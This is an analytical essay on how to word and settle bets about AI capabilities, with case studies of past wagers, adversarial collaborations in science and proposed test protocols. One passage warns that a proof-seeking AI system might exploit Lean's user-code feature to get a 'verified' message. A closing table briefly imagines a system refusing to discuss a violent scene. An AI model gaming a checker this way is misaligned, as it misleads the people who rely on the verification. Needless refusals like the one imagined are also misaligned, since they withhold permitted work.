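4. **Builders.** The believer chooses the model, tools and settings, and nobody helps the system after it starts, apart from clients answering its questions. A team of three experienced programmers builds the same program without AI. Both have three weeks, the same approved libraries and no internet access.

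For the first tier, the two analysts also translate the specification into formal statements before the building starts. They leave out anything they can't express that way, such as whether a screen is easy to read, and publish a list of the omissions. Along with the program, the system has to supply a proof that the program satisfies these statements. It passes a project if an independent checker accepts the proof and the proof relies only on agreed assumptions, which would include that the processor and operating system work correctly. The human teams don't attempt this tier because proving a program of this size could take them years and the result doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

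The second tier applies to all 24 programs, whether or not they come with a proof.

5. **Acceptance tests.** Hidden tests check every required feature, and a missing feature counts as a serious bug. Otherwise a program that did almost nothing would have almost no bugs.
6. **Hunt.** An engineer plants ten bugs in each program. Two teams of two hunters then search it separately for a week, using any tools they like, including AI. They may read the source code and the specification. The fee and the reward per bug are the same for human and machine programs.
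7. **Check on the hunters.** If the two teams together find fewer than eight of the planted bugs, a new pair of teams repeats the hunt.
8. **Judging.** Three judges reproduce each reported bug without knowing who built the program. They call it serious if it loses or corrupts data, gives a wrong result without warning, lets an intruder in, or prevents the user from doing something the specification requires.

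The system passes a project if nobody finds a serious bug that the system itself introduced, and it passes each tier if it fails at most one of the 12 projects. A system that fails 35% of projects would pass a tier about 4% of the time, and one that fails 5% of projects would fail a tier about 12% of the time. Opponents who want to detect a lower failure rate will need more projects.

The hunters may recognize the machine's work, since Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that models put most of their code into a few long files, while people spread it over many. Paying the same amount for every bug removes most of the incentive to search one kind of program harder. The hunters should also examine the proved programs, especially the unproved parts and the places where the formal statements don't match what the client wanted. If they find a serious bug there, the system can pass the first tier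 and fail the second on the same project, much as CompCert might have done in its early years.

Unpublished programs and human teams make this test expensive. According to DAPLab's *SRE Bench*, experts spent more than 5,000 hours, or about 260 per program, writing 19 private programs that averaged 16,900 lines. A team of three working for three weeks would provide 360 hours. At $100 an hour, the 12 human programs would cost $432,000 at 360 hours each, and the hunts would cost $384,000. Analysts, judges and clients would add about $8,000 per project, bringing the total to roughly $910,000 before rewards and computing costs.

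Testing the human programs is worth the money because they show how demanding the standard is. Suppose the hunters find serious bugs in four of the system's programs and nine of the human ones. The system has failed the second tier, so the sceptic wins a bet on whether AI can reliably write programs without serious bugs. But the believer has a good case for winning the Manifold version, which requires only that AI do no worse than people.

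## How past wagers on AI were settled

The wording of a bet on bug-free code can determine whether the sceptic or the believer wins. The same has happened with real bets about AI, so their records are useful evidence about which wordings work. The records are few and unrepresentative. Most come from people who write publicly about AI, and bettors are more likely to publish an account of a bet they won or quarrelled over than of one that ended quietly.

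### Five pictures

In June 2022, image models tended to draw the right things in the wrong arrangement. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected larger models to fix this. In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he took nine prompts that the language model GPT-2 had failed and tried them on a newer model, which succeeded on five to seven, depending on how strictly he marked. A reader called Vitor thought the problem was more fundamental, because the image models had no internal model of the world. The two bet $100 on what the best image model could do on 1 June 2025.

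Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. The model would draw ten pictures of each of five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
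- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art.

Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". He could choose the model, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a small hat. Vitor wrote in the comments under a post by Marcus that he was not conceding.

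Surge AI, a company that employs people to grade AI output, then showed the pictures to ten graders. Only the cat clearly passed. The graders split five to five on the best llama, partly because some saw a globe on its rump where Alexander saw a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Surge AI graded newer models in January 2024, and DALL-E 3 was one scene short of winning the bet. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader credited Google's Imagen 3 with four of the five scenes. Scott Alexander later gave it three, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander couldn't reach Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, to confirm the result, so he left the bet open.

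| Date | Model | Judge | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, later | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", although he counted the ball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture. Vitor also conceded, but he complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models and had announced, withdrawn and re-announced his victory, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

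The fixed scenes and named judge made it possible to settle the bet, but requiring every detail to be correct made the verdict depend so much on the grader that it was hard to predict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win in 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the question resolved as "No". They may have predicted the quality of the images roughly correctly but misjudged how Chen would grade them.

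Surge AI had a good way of checking close calls. It showed two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures to people who didn't know the prompt and asked them to describe what they saw. In one picture they saw a fox in lipstick floating beside the astronaut. In the other the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person thought it had a cherry in its mouth. Neither picture correctly showed the astronaut holding a fox in lipstick. This method wouldn't have helped with the cat, because the original wording left it unclear whether the hat belonged to the cat or the man.

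Vitor's main regret was the rule that only the best of ten pictures counted, which he thought made the task too easy. The arithmetic supports him. If a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, it will pass a given scene 65% of the time and win the bet 77% of the time. (The limit of ten did matter once. In 2022 another Google model, PARTI, passed two scenes and got a third right in its eleventh picture.)

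In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered the ability in question. He asked the same model for a row of five odd characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four consecutive times. He also pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data.

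Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. Alexander replied that the model did as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten got correct pictures from altered versions of two of Marcus's older examples. Marcus's other objection is stronger. Alexander had published a more complicated prompt that the model got wrong, so the two agreed on most of the facts. The bet had settled whether AI could draw scenes with about four details, and they were now arguing about scenes with ten.

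### Seven milestones and an early concession

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu challenged a forum post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would occur. The odds were even for the period to the start of 2026, or three to one in their favour for the period to the start of 2030. Within a year, Barnett had found fault with almost all the milestones.

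| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing earns 25%, and scores were rising quickly |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| More than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs can pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to think |
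| A training run that costs $1 billion or uses 10^30 operations | Likely if the existing trend continued for 3.5 years |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | He still thought he was right |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted the bet. One staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and the other staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to lose and preferred to pay right away.

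Nobody had to apply the resolution criteria, which were the most careful part of the offer. For the robot, they set a maximum error rate of 1%, specified a source for how long people take to do the dishes, and listed whom to email if the bettors disagreed. But the bettors hadn't looked closely at the tests, and the criteria couldn't make up for that. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded it a few months later, he found that a calculator website could solve some of the problems. The best score before then had been only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model.

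The bet also fitted the original dispute poorly. Accepting the three-to-one offer made sense only for someone more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would be met, but the forum post had claimed only a "more than 30%" chance of something more drastic. Someone could therefore agree with the post and still sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 version, but he took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

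So the concessions were weaker evidence of the bettors' beliefs than they might seem. One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the post's forecast of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett had moved his median date for AI transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047, but he saw a large gap between high test scores, the only thing the milestones measured well, and a transformed economy.

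### An examination that neither side wrote

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six new problems. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, about a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

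Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote down beforehand, as few bettors do, what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but he would learn little about several deeper disagreements between them.

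In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison reported OpenAI's statement that its model had worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. AI had therefore won gold, which Christiano had thought 8% likely, but had not solved the hardest problem, which he had thought 4% likely. The market on Manifold required one of the two men to acknowledge the result, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that it resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

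The Olympiad suited the purpose because the problems were new, the scoring was established and neither man had any influence over it. The arguments were about the conditions people had attached to it. In early 2025, some traders wanted to count a new model's score on the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest could still count, because the model had to exist before the exam.

Small differences in those conditions led to different results for the same contest. Yudkowsky had noticed that an existing prize, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open-source, and called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle". His forecast with Christiano left out that requirement, as did a separate $500 bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Other wagers kept similar conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the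 gold medal* (2025) required that people outside the company could use the model, and it resolved to "No" that July. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a market that depended on either the Grand Challenge or another prize recognizing a winner. In its last recorded trades, a "Yes" share cost a tenth of a cent.

People also learned less from the clean result than they had hoped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* explains that all five solved problems were easier than one that Google's AlphaProof system had solved earlier, while the sixth was much harder. The 2025 contest had no problems of intermediate difficulty, where progress would have been visible. Christiano had expected this kind of trouble, writing that gold requires only four full solutions in some years, so an AI with several chances might get a lucky set of problems. A former medallist replied that in 2015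 a program made of specialized solvers might have scored 35 points with no skill at the hardest type of problem. The Olympiad's organizers choose problems to rank teenagers and have no reason to spread them evenly across the range of difficulty for machines.

### Two older tests of language

A question tied to a contest can still go unresolved. A Metaculus question asked about "significant progress" in the 2018 Winograd schema contest and ended as "Ambiguous". Unlike an Olympiad medal, which has a published cut-off, "significant progress" can be judged only against a number that the question supplies. Such a question also needs a rule for what happens if the contest changes its format or attracts no entrants. Without a verdict, nobody could score the forecasts, whether they were 5% or 80%.

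The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to prevent such problems with detailed rules. In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges are to interview the machine and three people for two hours each, then say which is the machine. Two hours give a judge time to get past small talk and prepared jokes. In the list of related markets beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the machine has a 55% chance. The bet runs until 2029, so there is no verdict to learn from yet, and the rules can't prevent a later argument about whether the judges asked good questions.

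### Ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had roughly an 80% chance of being able to do and another she put at roughly 20%. She scored the predictions in August, with a lot of help from two AI models, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

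| Field | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
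| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad item was the easiest to score. Several AI systems got all 42 points in July, so it didn't matter which problem was the hardest.

The party was harder to judge, though the task is much more familiar. Nobody seemed to have documented an AI organizing one from start to finish. The two models Cotra used gave different answers. One was that it had probably happened without anyone reporting it, and the other was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second view but called the item unclear. She suspected that an AI could do it if someone spent more on the setup than a child's party is worth. According to Planned Obsolescence,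 her rules in January were to allow the AI roughly what a person would charge for the same job and to rely on well-informed friends where a test was impractical, but neither rule could provide an actual party to judge.

Nobody had documented an AI organizing a wedding or a birthday party, but she was sure only that the wedding hadn't happened. Automated wedding planning could make money, so she expected she would have heard about the first success. A lack of reports is good evidence of failure when a success would be profitable or newsworthy, but it is weak evidence about a birthday party, which an AI might organize without anyone thinking to write about it.

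The prediction about a mathematics paper was hard to settle because writing a paper involves both doing the mathematics and explaining it. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra was ready to count the item as achieved. Several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she called the item ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". If she had made separate predictions about the proof and the explanation, she could have judged each on its own.

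The wording of one item also changed between January and August. Cotra first asked for a win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* comparable to a top player's, after the AI had "some time" to learn. Her August version compares the AI with a top player who has practised for 50 hours, which is more precise and probably easier to meet. The change made no difference here, because AI agents with software built for this series of games had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 runs played two levels higher.

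How well calibrated Cotra was depends on whether the visual novel and the party count as successes. By August AI had definitely done two of the five tasks she considered more likely, or four with those included. She had expected four by December, so AI was either roughly on her schedule or well ahead of it. She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

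### Clean verdicts and the claims behind them

Nobody in these disputes denied that the models had scored 35 at the Olympiad, but people disagreed about what the score meant. With the pictures, people disagreed about the scoring itself. The five scenes tested something close to the ability that Alexander and Vitor disagreed about, so someone had to judge each picture and decide, for example, whether a globe counted as a bell. Bettors can avoid that kind of argument by choosing an outside examination, but they then depend on how well the examination matches their claim.

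An unclear measure causes similar trouble when there is no bet. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a dozen public forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Amodei's wording doesn't rule out counting lines, and someone who did so might have reached a different verdict.

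Some newer bets leave the difficult word undefined and name a person to decide whether it applies. Taylor lists a $1,000 bet on whether a named mathematician will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The bet will almost certainly be settled if he is still willing to judge it, but the result will reflect his opinion, so the bettors have to trust his taste as well as his honesty.

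Cotra points out a bias in all such lists. She chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. When a problem has a checkable answer, an examiner can mark it and a company can train a model on it. Barnett's experience fits this pattern. He gave up soonest on the milestones that were test scores and still defended the one about a dishwashing robot, which needed a long paragraph of conditions.

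Taylor's results seem to point the other way, because most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI. But several of those were broad, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and she notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are usually optimists about AI. If AI were improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test, believers could win well-specified bets even as broad predictions overestimated AI. In that case, a series of wins would show less about AI's general ability than the number of wins suggests.

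## How opponents can agree on a test in advance

Vitor regretted the ten-picture rule only after losing his bet, and Barnett looked closely at his tests only after publishing his offer. Either man could have noticed the weakness before committing to the terms. Scientists can argue about such problems early through adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design a study together and state beforehand which results would change their minds.

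### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned how hard this is from a friendly dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls designing experiments and getting her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed tests of his theory. He called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit".

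His explanation is that reasoning backwards from a known result is easier than reasoning forwards to an unexpected one. Before the experiment, a theorist can't see how her theory could produce the unwelcome result, so she agrees that it couldn't. Once she has the result, she only needs to find a small addition to the theory to explain it. People who go back on such agreements are therefore usually sincere.

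His best-documented collaboration concerned a famous puzzle. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought that some of these mistakes came from the word "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the mistake to disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the mistake would remain. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data, which appear in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

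| Experiment | Average estimate, bank tellers | Average estimate, bank tellers active in the movement | Whose prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one other group to estimate | 24.6 | 40.2 | Kahneman's |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig, with no other group | 21.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig's |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman, with five other groups | 14.3 | 22.8 | Kahneman's |

Different students made the two estimates in each row. Each man's own experiment supported his view, and they still disagreed at the end. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments, while Hertwig thought it too early to say that the ambiguity played no role. But Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people avoided the mistake under some conditions.

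Kahneman came to believe that theorists choose experiments likely to favour them without noticing that they are doing it. That is a good reason to distrust a test of AI that only a believer or only a sceptic has designed. Mellers and colleagues drew up eight rules from their experience, which in brief are:

1. Propose joint research instead of writing a critique, with a trusted arbiter if the differences are deep.
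2. Agree on a first study, and have the arbiter record which results would change each side's mind and how each would interpret unwelcome ones.
3. If the dispute involves unpublished data, repeat that study first.
4. Accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and allow each side one more.
5. Publish together, with separate discussions of a fixed length if disagreements remain.
6. Let the arbiter control the data and publish even if one side stops cooperating.
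7. Work quickly, to deadlines.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

The fourth rule suits research better than wagers, because a wager has to end. Bettors can keep most of the rule's benefit if the first test decides who gets the money and the loser can then propose a second test that affects only what people believe.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, Cogitate, began in Seattle in 2018, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. It tested two theories. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the way a system's parts influence one another as a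 whole, and places it mainly towards the back of the human brain.

The theories predict different brain activity when someone looks at a picture for a second and a half. Dehaene's side predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Tononi's side predicted that regions at the back would stay active and synchronized with one another the whole time. Both sides endorsed the predictions in writing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out which outcomes would support, challenge or refute each theory.

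Laboratories committed to neither theory then studied 256 people, using brain scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes. They tuned their methods on a third of the scanner and sensor data and ran the actual test on the rest. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported that each theory passed some tests and failed an important one. The researchers found no lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and no burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared.

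Both sides then found ways to explain their failed predictions. Boly, Koch and Tononi (2025) wrote that the results corroborated their theory's overall claim. They suggested that the synchrony was missing because there were only 12 electrodes in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, or because they had predicted the wrong frequency. In the same supplement as Boly and colleagues, Dehaene suggested that participants were already thinking about something else when each picture vanished, so they never consciously noticed it disappear.

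The complaint about electrodes has some merit. Before the pandemic, the researchers had planned to recruit 50 patients, and they relaxed a registered rule about which electrodes to include because too few met it. The two sides could have avoided the argument by agreeing that this part of the test would be void if there were fewer than a set number of electrodes. Changing the predicted frequency afterwards is a weaker response, because it amounts to a new prediction.

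Dehaene's reply has a basis in the protocol, which predicted a burst at the end of a picture "if this offset is consciously detected". But nobody checked whether participants had detected it. Similarly, a sceptic who predicts that AI will fail "if the novel is truly original" can dismiss any success by saying the novel wasn't original, unless the opponents also agree on how to tell whether it is.

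Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Zimmer (2025) reports that 124 experts had already signed a letter in 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting that the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. A later article from the workspace theory camp, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counts several of the findings as confirmations and makes a similar objection. Because participants could clearly see every picture, the study could not compare conscious with unconscious perception. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that he thinks the theories could be compared only by leaving out their core claims.

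Seth hopes that onlookers will change their minds even if the rivals don't. There is no strong sign of that yet, but the disagreement has become more specific, and researchers are following it up. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in monkeys and mice.

A simpler bet had a clearer outcome. In 1998 Christof Koch, one of Tononi's allies, bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that science would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. In 2023 Koch conceded and handed over a bottle on stage. The terms were far vaguer than Cogitate's, but vagueness can matter much less when the loser is willing to concede.

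### The Randi challenge

The magician James Randi designed his challenge for people he didn't expect to concede. The James Randi Educational Foundation offered a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal ability under agreed conditions. The most important rule in its *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011) is that both parties agree beforehand on what the applicant will do, within what limits, and "what will constitute both a positive and a negative result". The applicant might first give a demonstration that didn't count, to check that the conditions were fair. A preliminary test came next, then a formal one for the prize. After both parties accepted the protocol, any change required a new agreement signed by everyone.

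Randi wanted results that needed no interpretation. "No judges are appointed, because none are necessary," he says in New Humanist's *They should have seen it coming*. Suppose a dowser says she can tell which of ten covered buckets contains water. If she has to find it in at least five rounds out of ten, someone who is only guessing will pass about one test in 600, and anyone can count the score.

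More than a thousand people applied before the foundation ended the challenge in 2015, and nobody won. But many applications never led to a test. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*, if the parties couldn't agree on a protocol, the application ended and neither side was blamed. A failed negotiation doesn't show whether the applicant had the claimed powers. The terms were also uneven, since applicants paid all their own costs and the foundation chose where to hold the formal test.

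The rules of Randi's prize also stated that paying it would not mean the foundation acknowledged the supernatural. The foundation would have accepted the result but not the obvious conclusion. A sceptic about AI could do the same, so an agreement should cover what the parties will conclude from the result as well as who will pay.

### Rules, judges or both

Unlike the dowser's claim, many claims about AI are hard to test by counting. Opponents can rely on mechanical criteria, a panel with discretion, or both.

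Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose mechanical criteria in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt would receive $25,000 if there was a crash by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if there wasn't. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion. Anyone with the companies' figures could settle the bet. But if share prices collapsed while revenue kept growing, Remmelt would lose even though many people would call it a crash.

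Marcus and Brundage took the opposite approach. They will choose a panel by mutual agreement, and it will have "broad discretion". Discretion helps judges assess tasks such as writing a persuasive brief and deal with situations that nobody foresaw. However, the published terms don't specify who the judges will be, how many there will be, or what happens if the bettors can't agree on them. By the end of 2027 each man will probably be able to guess how any well-known candidate would vote. They would do better to choose the panel now. If they can't agree, each could name one judge, and those two judges could choose a third.

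Forecasters have proposed a standing "resolution council" of AI researchers to rule on questions with no obvious source for an answer. One question that used the idea was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve as true if there was a credible report of such a score on a published set of problems, or if a council judged that such a model was 95% likely to be feasible for a sufficiently competent developer.

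This mixture covers abilities that nobody has bothered to demonstrate, which the Marcus–Brundage terms also try to cover. But the council's verdict in such a case would be a forecast, which a loser could reasonably doubt. Running the test is better if there is money for it. The opponents can then use rules to settle anything countable and have judges rule on a short list of other matters, such as whether a novel leaked. The judges should have no power to change the pass mark.

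### How often written questions prove ambiguous

Even ordinary words can make a question impossible to settle. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London". The phrase could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart.

In *Question writing*, Metaculus tells authors to aim for tight criteria, but it has still had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them and annulled three, which suggests a rate of about 4%, though anything from 1% to 8% is plausible. All three were annulled because the necessary data didn't exist.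 A US government shutdown had interrupted one source, and the other two had never published the figures needed. Naming a second source in advance would often prevent this.

Other experts rated 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve. When three AI agents looked up the answers, they disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or nearly 9%, although every question had passed an automatic check for ambiguity. Some of those disagreements were probably mistakes by the agents, which wrongly answered about 5% of the questions overall.

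Most of these questions were about topics such as court cases, policy and markets, which are easier to define than a "cogent, persuasive" brief. Even if each of ten tasks had only an 8% chance of proving ambiguous, the rate at Metaculus, and the tasks were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was ambiguous. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, an ambiguous task would matter only if the number of clear successes was close to eight.

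### Mending "arbitrary proofs"

The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the bet's clause on converting "arbitrary" proofs. After he discussed his concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, the bettors added a footnote with new terms.

| Original problem | Amendment | Still to fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Arbitrary" could mean every proof ever published | 20 papers from different areas of mathematics | Who chooses the papers, and from which list |
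| A short proof may rely on thousands of pages of earlier work | Papers may use only material in formal libraries, or material that at most N further pages connect to those libraries | The value of N, still marked "TBA", and the date of the libraries |
| No pass mark | 20 successes out of 20 | How many attempts the system gets, and what happens if a paper is wrong |

The believer got a test that AI could pass, and the sceptic kept a demanding standard. A system needs to succeed on about 96.6% of such papers to have an even chance of converting all 20 papers.

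Requiring a perfect score also makes errors in the papers matter. A proof checker will reject a proof that contains a real error, however good the AI is. If 2% of papers had errors that nobody could repair, a third of tests would include at least one such paper, and even a flawless system would fail those tests. The bettors could replace a paper when independent mathematicians confirm that it has such an error.

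Someone must also compare each formal theorem with the original, because the checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a careless translation could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post about a wager on the proof checker Lean, points out that Lean lets users run their own code while it turns source text into a proof. This is convenient for mathematicians, but a system that has learned to aim for a "verified" message might exploit it. To guard against this, the judges could recheck the finished proofs with a separate program.

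The machine-checked proofs of 2026 make success on this task look much more likely. Huiberts reported that the proof checker Lean accepted OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a long-standing problem about many-sided shapes in high dimensions, in November. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform. Sceptics can no longer argue that research mathematics by AI is too complicated to write in a form that a machine can check.

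But these proofs don't meet the amended clause, because OpenAI chose which results to announce, and the clause requires success on every paper in a varied set. Converting other people's papers also means filling in steps that their authors thought too obvious to write down. Marcus and Brundage could settle the matter well before their deadline by fixing N, drawing 20 papers and running the test.

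### From a quarrel to an agreement

Litt's objection came early enough to improve the bet. Opponents can look for such problems deliberately before they sign.

1. They find the real disagreement by comparing the scores they expect and explaining what a surprising score would mean.
2. They rule on invented borderline results. Each gives a verdict alone, and they rewrite the terms wherever the verdicts differ.
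3. They run a pilot on current systems and on people, using material that won't count. If careful people fail, the questions are probably at fault.
4. Each tries to break the test. The sceptic looks for a cheap trick that passes, such as a program that answers from the publisher's blurb. The believer looks for good human readers who fail.
5. Each imagines having lost and writes the best excuse they can think of. They either change the test to remove the excuse or agree in writing not to use it.
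6. They fix the judges, the budget, the deadline, who pays, and what makes the bet void.
7. They publish the agreement before the test starts.

Finding a question that would bring opponents closer together is hard when their disagreement is broad. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for such questions between two groups with very different estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The median pair of forecasters were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected one of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 to close only about 1.2 points of that gap. A test on novels can do much more to settle a dispute about novels than a dispute about whether AI will become dangerous.

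The fifth step is an attempt to use Kahneman's 15 points before the result arrives. Imagining a defeat won't make anyone as inventive as suffering one, so some excuses will escape. For the second step, opponents in a dispute about novels might invent cases like these:

| Invented case | Possible ruling |
|---|---|
| The system refuses to discuss a violent scene | The answer is wrong, since a reader would have answered |
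| An answer is right but cites the wrong page | It counts if the passage it quotes supports it |
| A newspaper prints a chapter before the test | The novel stays if the company fixed the model earlier and the system has no web access |
| The company withdraws the model halfway through | The test is void unless the company can still run the same version |
| The believer contacts a grader | The believer loses |

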